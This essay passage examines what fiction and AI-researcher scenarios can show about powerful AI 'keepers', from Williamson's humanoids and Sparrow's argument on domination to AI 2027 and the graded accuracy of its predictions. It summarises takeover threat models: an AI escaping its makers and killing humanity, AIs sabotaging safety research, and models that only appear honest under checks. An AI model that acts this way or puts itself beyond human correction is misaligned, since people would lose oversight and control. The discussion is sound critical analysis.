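A story can draw attention to a possibility that nobody had considered. The film *Fail Safe* (1964) shows American bombers attacking the Soviet Union by accident, despite the controls meant to prevent it. Currie and colleagues point out that people who want to know how a plan might fail can't wait until it does, so they have to imagine a failure. The film misrepresented the real procedures, so its particular route to war probably didn't exist. People could find this out by comparing the film with the procedures, which they can't yet do with a story about a keeper.

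An invented case can also refute a general rule. The claim that a certain kind of ruler would always be good for people covers every possible ruler of that kind, so one coherent counterexample is enough to refute it. Inventing a cruel keeper would not refute a claim about what usually happens, such as "most keepers would be kind."

Stories can also show that two seemingly compatible values conflict. For example, a keeper that is supposed to keep people safe and do what they ask has to choose between the two when somebody asks for a motorcycle.

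None of this shows how likely an outcome is. Lamarque observes that a critic may admire one novel for developing the theme that hope springs eternal and another for the theme that hopelessness prevails, without feeling any need to choose. Similarly, a reader can enjoy both Banks's considerate Minds and Williamson's suffocating robots. As forecasts, the two would conflict, and nothing in either author's work could show which was better.

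Alex Fisher's *In defence of fictional examples* argues that fiction can sometimes establish that something really occurs. The philosopher Miranda Fricker used *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a jury disbelieves a black defendant, to illustrate the injustice people suffer when prejudice makes others doubt their word. Harper Lee invented the trial, but the racial prejudice in it matches what readers know of the real American South. Fisher's defence depends on that match, so it can't cover AI keepers, because no real ones exist.

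Fisher also worries about cases that are too simple. Philosophers have used a scenario in which torturing a suspect is the only way to find a ticking bomb, and many people conclude from it that torture is permissible, at least in principle. The scenario leaves out that torture is a very poor way to get true information. When people consider realistic cases, in which torture would probably fail, they no longer approve. *The Epistemic Value of Speculative Fiction* (2015) similarly argues that long stories, with their seemingly irrelevant details, let readers appraise the consequences of an idea better than short thought experiments do.

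Borstner and Todorović prefer to extract the thought experiment from a story and discard the rest. They try this on two pieces by Ursula Le Guin. In one, "The Matter of Seggri", a planet has sixteen adult women for every man, and the women keep men out of education, supposedly for the men's own good. A sound argument remains without the plot, because the women use the same excuses men have used against women, and readers know those excuses are false about men.

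Le Guin's satire about vegetarians fares worse. It describes the agony of vegetables as people chop and boil them, to suggest that sparing animals is pointless if plants suffer too. But farm animals eat plants, so eating meat kills more plants than eating plants directly. The vivid description of the vegetables' suffering makes this flaw much easier to miss.

An anonymous reviewer asked Borstner and Todorović why anyone needs the story, since a reader who knows which of its details matter must already understand its point. They don't think they have a full answer, and add that readers may take from a story whatever confirms what they already believe. Part of an answer is that recognizing a good point is easier than inventing one. A reader who would never have thought of Williamson's robots can still work out which of their features do harm.

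### The argument inside "With Folded Hands"

Underhill, the main character, sells household robots in a small town. He finds a new shop run by small black robots called humanoids, which follow the rule "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". They work for nothing, and they soon replace the town's police officers and bank clerks and put Underhill out of business. They also stop people from doing anything dangerous. When somebody refuses to be happy under their care, they operate on that person's brain.

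Underhill's lodger, Sledge, invented the humanoids on another planet after one of his earlier discoveries led to a catastrophic war. He wanted machines that nobody could misuse, so he made sure that no human, including himself, could interfere with them. He and Underhill try to destroy the central machine that controls the humanoids, but their weapon fails. After Sledge's operation, Underhill hastily assures the humanoids that he is perfectly happy. He rides home with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

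| Feature of the story | What needs it |
|---|---|
| The humanoids put guarding people ahead of obeying them | The argument |
| They treat any risk of injury as harm | The argument |
| They are capable enough to enforce their rule everywhere | The argument |
| Nobody can change the rule or dismiss them | The argument |
| They operate on people who stay unhappy | Mainly the plot |
| They are small, black and identical | The plot |
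| Underhill sells a rival product | The plot |
| Their inventor happens to rent a room in Underhill's house | The plot |
| A war on another planet led to their invention | The plot |
| One central machine controls them all, and a weapon might destroy it | The plot |

The operations are the hardest feature to classify. They extend the humanoids' idea of harm from injuries to unhappiness, and they are the reason a patient's contentment proves nothing. But the humanoids would be bad keepers even if they left unhappy people alone to complain.

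The features in the first four rows support this argument:

1. The machines prevent harm to people whenever they can, even when those people object.
2. They count every risk of injury as harm.
3. Most activities that people value carry some risk of injury.
4. The machines are able to prevent these activities.
5. Therefore, they will prevent most of the activities that people value.
6. Nobody can change the machines' rule or dismiss them.
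7. Therefore, people can't recover what they have lost.

If people need some of those activities for a good life, a powerful machine could sincerely protect them and want nothing for itself, yet still fail to give them good lives. Sledge believed that sincere protection and selflessness would be enough, which is a tempting view. Readers can check the third premise against their own week, which probably included a hot stove, a flight of stairs and a road. Most people would also accept that a life without anything of the kind would be poor, however comfortable.

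The other premises describe Williamson's humanoids, and his story is no reason to think they describe any machine that people will build. A designer who had read it would presumably try not to build a machine that fits the second premise. So the argument doesn't change how probable such a keeper is.

### Changing one detail at a time

Daniel Dennett introduced the term "intuition pump" in 1980 for an imagined case built to draw out an intuitive judgement. He was criticizing a thought experiment by John Searle that he considered misleading, though he later stressed that good intuition pumps are valuable. Crediting the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, he advised treating such a case as a device covered in knobs and turning each one to see whether the judgement changes.

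If the humanoids allowed risks that people had knowingly chosen, a woman who wanted to climb a cliff would hear an honest estimate of the danger, borrow a good rope, and go. The second premise would be false, so the argument would stop before the fifth step, and life in Underhill's town would be much better. The humanoids would still have to decide what counts as a knowing choice, for example when a twelve-year-old wants to climb or a drunk man wants to drive. Human courts face the same difficulty, but people can appeal a court's decision or change the law, while the humanoids' decision would be final.

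Asking for consent has a less predictable effect. A version in which the humanoids asked only once, at the start, seems hardly better than Williamson's. A man might sign because they offered to nurse his sick mother, then find twenty years later that he couldn't withdraw, and his grandchildren would never have signed anything.

If the humanoids asked before each intervention and accepted a refusal, Sledge would still have his memory, and most of the horror would disappear. But a machine that understood people well enough could get them to agree to nearly anything, as CelestAI does in the pony story. And the people in the town would have no way to make the humanoids keep asking.

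Now suppose the humanoids are as smothering as Williamson made them, but will leave if the town votes to dismiss them. Because people can dismiss them, they are no longer AI keepers but an irritating service, like a school that won't let children run in the playground. Parents can complain to the school or take their children elsewhere. This changes the verdict more than either of the other changes, because people who can dismiss a machine can also correct its other faults. Without that power, even people whose humanoids lend out climbing ropes would depend on the humanoids' willingness to keep lending them.

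Painting the humanoids yellow, or removing Sledge and his weapon, would still leave two separate complaints. A better rule could fix the first, that the humanoids protect people too much, but not the second, that nobody can overrule them.

A changed verdict shows that a detail influences the reader, though it may be a detail that shouldn't. Readers would probably forgive the humanoids a good deal if they had warm voices and large brown eyes. The experiments on nationality and levers warn of this kind of influence. So a reader who finds that a detail changes the verdict also has to say why it should. Unlike brown eyes, the power of dismissal should change the verdict, because it lets people correct mistakes.

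This also partly answers the reviewer's question. A reader can change details without knowing beforehand which ones matter, and then look for reasons.

### A kind owner's pet

Sparrow makes the second complaint without using any characters, in the paper that opens with the remark attributed to Minsky. He relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived an old republican idea of freedom (unrelated to the American party). Pettit thinks people can lack freedom even when nobody stops them from doing what they want, because they may be able to do it only as long as somebody powerful allows it. The more familiar view of freedom requires only that nobody stops them.

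Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. He calls interference arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to take account of people's interests as those people see them, so even rare, wise or kind interference can be arbitrary.

The argument about AI is that a superintelligence in control could interfere in any human choice, and nobody could make it respect human interests or overrule it if it didn't. It would therefore dominate people, even if it never interfered with anyone, and people who are dominated aren't free. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house, but the owner could shut it in the kitchen tomorrow, and the dog would have no say.

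Sparrow argues that a friendly AI would still have arbitrary power even if it interfered only for people's good, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Power is compatible with freedom only if people can contest the ruler's decisions and stop the ruler if it fails to convince them. The ultimate check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that nobody could overthrow one, which is why they are so anxious for it to be friendly.

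Sparrow thinks a proposal to make the AI a civil servant, which would ask people what they want and carry it out, fails for the same reason. The AI would still be a ruler that listens only because it likes to, so it could stop. He does see some merit in the idea, since people already use machines to pursue their own goals.

A harder case is an AI guaranteed never to want to act against people. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits, but he maintains that people would still be at the AI's mercy because it could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he points out that a machine with fixed motives might also have a fixed and mistaken idea of what is good for people.

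This last reply is the weakest part of his case. The difference between a machine that certainly never will want to harm people and one that never can is very small, and it seems strange for everybody's freedom to depend on it. Also, if the mere ability to interfere were enough to make someone unfree, nobody would ever have been free, because a person's neighbours could overpower her if they all joined together. A republican can answer that the neighbours would first have to agree with one another and defy the law, whereas a keeper would need nobody's agreement. Pettit's definition allows for this because domination comes in degrees, and a keeper's would be close to the maximum.

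Someone could accept Sparrow's conclusion about freedom and still choose the keeper. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he insists on calling the prospect a threat. A woman dying of a disease that only the keeper could cure might reasonably disagree that it is a threat.

The pet comparison is a small intuition pump, and like other comparisons with animals it can mislead. But the argument doesn't depend on it. Sparrow notes that many women and many employees already know what it is like to live under someone who can interfere with them on a whim, and how much effort it takes not to annoy that person.

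Even if the point can be argued this plainly, Currie and colleagues suggest that a story could still remind people vividly of something they know but might be tempted to ignore. Officials who had read Sparrow might agree with every step and still hand over control to a machine that ran the hospitals well. Remembering Underhill sitting with his hands folded might make them hesitate.

Yudkowsky, who both writes fiction and criticizes arguments based on it, makes a bolder claim. LessWrong's *Fiction* page quotes him as saying that "fiction conveys experience". Currie's doubts apply here too. Nobody has shown that what people imagine while reading resembles what they would feel in the real situation.

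### Unable to do without the machine

A right to dismiss the humanoids would be of little use if people couldn't live without them. E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is about this kind of dependence. People live underground, each in a small room where a vast system called the Machine provides everything, including food, music and medical care, at the press of a button. They lecture to one another through screens and rarely meet. By the end of the story, nobody understands the whole Machine. The music begins to jar and the bathwater to smell, and people complain, then get used to it. When the Machine stops, they die in their tunnels.

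Forster's Machine may not be a keeper. It shows no clear sign of wanting anything, and human committees still exist, though they can do less and less. People are trapped anyway. The argument is that people will stop practising a skill when a system does the job better, and that a skill nobody practises eventually dies out. If enough skills are lost this way, people can no longer survive without the system, even though nobody decided to become dependent on it.

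The Machine has to break down for the plot to work, but the argument doesn't depend on the breakdown. A superintelligence might well maintain itself for longer than any human civilization has lasted. Even if the Machine ran perfectly forever, nobody in the tunnels could safely switch it off.

Dependence is a matter of degree. People today would also struggle without electricity, and most are right not to give it up. Hospitals prepare for outages by keeping generators and testing them regularly. A town that wanted a real power to dismiss its humanoids would similarly have to keep some people driving ambulances and setting bones, even though the humanoids did both jobs better.

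## Do the scenarios written by AI researchers face the same objection?

Some of the people who warn against learning from fiction also write it. Yudkowsky has published stories about AI for years, and his book with Soares includes a long story about human extinction. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, which went viral. It tells a story about the next few years of AI and gives dates for the events. These writers all want readers to learn something about real machines.

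### Three stories with a purpose

In Yudkowsky's "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), an AI gets human happiness nearly right. Stephen Grass, a married man, wakes up on Mars and meets the AI, which appears as a withered old figure. It has moved the men to Mars and the women to Venus because it thinks specially designed partners would make them happier than their husbands and wives could. A beautiful, sympathetic woman is waiting for him. One of the many safety rules the AI's programmer gave it is that it will die once 90 percent of people want it dead.

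Because of that rule, the AI isn't a keeper in the strict sense. The story also has an outraged husband and a machine that patiently explains itself to him, which make for a good scene whether or not they are likely. One reader complained that Grass never mentions missing coworkers or people he plays games with. Another answered that the story shows only one of countless ways an almost correct design could fail.

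The extinction story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about Sable, an AI trained by a company called Galvanic. Sable develops goals that its makers didn't intend, escapes their control, and acquires money and human helpers. It later releases a virus that causes cancer, and people turn to AI for treatments and for robots to replace lost workers. Humanity survives for as long as Sable needs it. Then Sable uses up the Earth for its own purposes and everyone dies.

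Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, summarized its plot in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). In early 2027, AIs do nearly all the programming at a leading company, which the story calls OpenBrain. China steals OpenBrain's model, and the AIs improve themselves, becoming superintelligent within about a year. Staff notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

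The story then splits into two endings. If the committee races on, the AIs kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. If it slows down, the American AIs turn out to share human aims, though nobody could be sure of this beforehand. The first ending briefly shows the AIs as keepers of human-like creatures they have engineered. These creatures are as different from people as corgis are from wolves, and they sit in offices all day and approve of everything the AIs do.

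### The case against them

Each of these stories describes one course of events, or two in the case of *AI 2027*, so it can't show how unsure its authors are. The date in *AI 2027*'s title is the clearest example. When the team began writing, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median estimate of about 2027, meaning he thought the main events were as likely to come before then as after. By the time they published, his median had moved later. Lifland told AXRP that shifting the story by a year or two would have been a lot of work.

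In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's drafts, advised readers to treat *AI 2027* as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than most of the futures the team expected. Although the scenario's title names a single year, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, guesses that most of the authors put the chance of transformative superintelligence before 2045 at well under 90 percent.

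Each added detail also makes the story less probable, which people overlook when they commit the conjunction fallacy. Lifland recalled giving roughly a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals that the AIs have in the story. In the jasmi.news interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo accepts the general point and calls the chance of exactly this scenario "extremely small".

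Leaving out everything improbable would also be a mistake, because the resulting history would be too calm. Lifland imagines an upheaval with a 3 percent chance each month. A writer who picks the most likely event every month will never include it, yet the chance of at least one such upheaval over two years is about 52 percent. Lifland suspects that *AI 2027* still has too few strange events. Adding one makes the general picture more realistic, even though that particular event probably won't happen.

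The need to hold an audience also affected *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo says the content was the team's best guess, and that Alexander then rewrote it several times to make it more entertaining. The finished story has a leaked memo, a theft by a foreign power and, much like the captain's switch in *WALL-E*, one vote that decides the fate of humanity. Lifland gives other reasons for the two endings. The team wanted to work out what success would require, and feared that a single ending would make them look too confident. They also tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem in a few months, but couldn't make the politics believable. Such an ending may be politically unlikely, or the team may just have failed to imagine how it could happen.

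Readers of another Yudkowsky story, "On Fleshling Safety", argued over whether its invented examples were being used as evidence. In the story, two machines, Klurl and Trapaucius, debate whether the fleshy creatures on a distant planet could become dangerous. Trapaucius is sure that they couldn't, and Klurl gives examples of how they might. The planet turns out to be Earth, so it closely matches Klurl's examples when the machines arrive.

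Klurl's examples come true in the story, which makes them look like better predictions than his reasoning could support. One reader called this a cheat, comparing it to a story in which a character prays and then wins the lottery. That story, the reader argued, would offer fictional evidence for prayer, even though prayers and lotteries are real. Klurl's story could have shown many near misses instead.

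A defender of the story replied that an invented outcome is fair if it is reasonably typical. Someone who fails to build a table, takes a woodworking class and then succeeds is a fair example because classes often help, but the lottery winner isn't, because most people who pray for a win don't get one. The defender added that Klurl repeatedly denies being able to predict exactly what they will find, but conceded that some readers might conclude that such predictions are possible.

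The defender's test is good, but readers can apply it only if they already know how often classes and prayers work. Nobody has comparable knowledge about superintelligences, so readers have to look outside the story to judge whether Sable's victory is more like the table or the lottery ticket.

Kokotajlo wants to counter the illusion of certainty with more scenarios, so that people see a branching tree of futures. The team held a contest for new scenarios, but it drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor. More scenarios could also cause a different error. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterward, the probabilities they assigned to a complete set of non-overlapping outcomes added up to more than 100 percent, because outcomes seemed more likely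 once the experts had pictured how they might happen. The experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were generally his better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

Suppose a reader gives extinction a 50 percent chance, a custodial outcome 30 percent and everything else 20 percent. After reading a vivid story about each, the reader raises these estimates to 60, 45 and 35 percent, which add up to 140. Dividing each by 1.4 is a partial remedy, and gives about 43, 32 and 25 percent. The estimate for extinction is now lower than it was at the start, even though the reader found the story about it convincing. Someone who had read only that story would have had no total to check.

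### Can readers separate the story from the argument?

The usual defence is that the story illustrates a separate argument. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for extinction before they introduce Sable, and say that the story's details aren't a prediction. They compare the future to an ice cube in hot water, which anyone can predict will melt even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. On Norton's view of thought experiments, a critic should therefore ignore the virus and examine the argument. Lifland takes a similar position on the biological weapon in *AI 2027*. He thinks that once misaligned AIs run everything, human extinction doesn't depend on any one method.

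Suppose a critic shows that Galvanic's security staff would have caught Sable in the first week. Yudkowsky and Soares can use this defence to reply that a real superintelligence would have found another way, and they may be right. But if a failure in the plot wouldn't weaken their argument, Sable's success in the plot can't support it.

The story and the argument are also harder to separate in *AI 2027* than in the book. The website has supplements on computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress and the goals AIs might have. Lifland says the team did much of the work on computing power early and put the results into the story. They finished the forecasts of timelines and speed later. Those forecasts affected the spacing of some milestones, but the team used them mostly to explain the reasoning behind a story that already existed. Readers who assume the plot was calculated from the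 supplements will give the plot too much credit.

No experiment seems to have tested whether readers of these stories manage the separation. Kokotajlo says people sometimes think he is announcing what will happen, though most don't. He told the podcast of Lawfare, a site about law and national security, that the real future would probably differ from the story in many ways. In Marsh and Fazio's experiments, general warnings like this didn't help readers pick out false details. Lifland says one purpose of a scenario is to make the subject feel more pressing or real than an abstract argument would. If it succeeds, readers will feel more certain without having learned any new reason to be.

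Readers who doubt the biological weapon may still accept what *AI 2027* treats as routine. It calls the leading company OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and puts its rivals three to nine months behind. Many readers would take that gap as background, though the committee's vote depends on how much of its lead the company can risk losing.

The people who write a scenario may learn more from it than its readers do. Kokotajlo's team ran war games while planning *AI 2027*, and in one of them the players asked their advanced AIs to build reliable lie detectors. The detectors made treaties easier to enforce, because each government could question the other's leaders every day. They also let a president test his own officials' loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says the team hadn't thought of any of this before. The game gave the team a possibility to investigate,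 though it doesn't show that such machines are coming.

### Grading a story with dates

*AI 2027* attached dates and quantities to its events, so people could check its claims. Kokotajlo has described a workshop where some participants wrote a timeline of events and others wrote a day in the life of a character in 2035. The character's day might be just as thoughtful, but nobody could use it in 2026 to tell whether events were heading toward that future.

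Daniel Kokotajlo had written a scenario before AI 2027. His essay "What 2026 Looks Like" (2021), published before ChatGPT, covered the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten praises its accuracy and lists some of its mistakes. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, about a year and a half earlier than he had predicted, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda he expected didn't happen. The magazine Asterisk had him evaluate the essay in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026).

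In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated, for each measurable prediction, how fast the world had moved compared with the story. A value of 1 meant that progress was on schedule, and 0.5 meant that it was half as fast. They also judged whether each of the story's descriptions of 2025 was accurate.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What the graders found |
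|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | By June | By October |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

They found that measurable progress overall had run at about 65 percent of the story's pace, though most of the story's descriptions were on schedule. The best programming score rose 2.5 points from its starting level of 72 percent, compared with 13 points in the story. At that overall pace, the story's 2027 rise to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

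Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, and the result depended on their choices. When they averaged all 15 predictions, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84. They preferred to average by category, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. That choice was reasonable, and it lowered their score. Some of the grades were harder for anyone else to check. For example, one reader pointed out that the story says companies update their models "frequently" without defining the word, which makes it easy to give credit.

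The hardest item to grade was how much AI speeds up AI research. Nobody measures this well, so the graders compared their old estimate with a new one. They had also lowered their estimate of where things stood when the story began, and one of them explained in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that this revision was the main reason for a very low mark. The AI Futures Project has also suggested that the mark may have been too harsh.

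In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story again and put progress at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace. This doesn't necessarily mean progress had sped up since February, because the graders had dropped some older predictions. These included the programming score that had done so badly, but also the computing predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on schedule. The graders called a prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error, though they wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey to measure it. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects as it does in the story.

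Outside graders would make the result more trustworthy, but they would have trouble scoring the plot. A writer at FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the timelines work, sees many parallels between the story and real events. He also says a story is hard to score because he can't measure how many of its details were right or how close they came.

### Why no keeper scenario can be graded yet

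The predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade were mainly about money, computing power and what AIs can do. Their success is some evidence against people who expected much slower progress. It provides almost no evidence about what an AI would do with people once it had taken control, since someone who expected AIs to be kind could have predicted the same revenue.

The story's claims about AIs' goals were harder to grade. It describes a company training its model to follow a written set of goals and rules, hoping to make it helpful, harmless and honest. The graders noted that this was already true when they published, and called it an easy prediction. The story also describes researchers who can't tell whether the model is honest or has only learned to look honest when they check, but the graders gave no verdict on that.

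The main claims of a scenario about a keeper can't be tested until after a takeover. Suppose two forecasters copy *AI 2027* word for word up to the end of 2027, but then write different endings. In one, the AI releases its weapon in 2030. In the other, it moves everyone into comfortable sealed cities and never lets them out. Both versions would have received the same marks in February and August.
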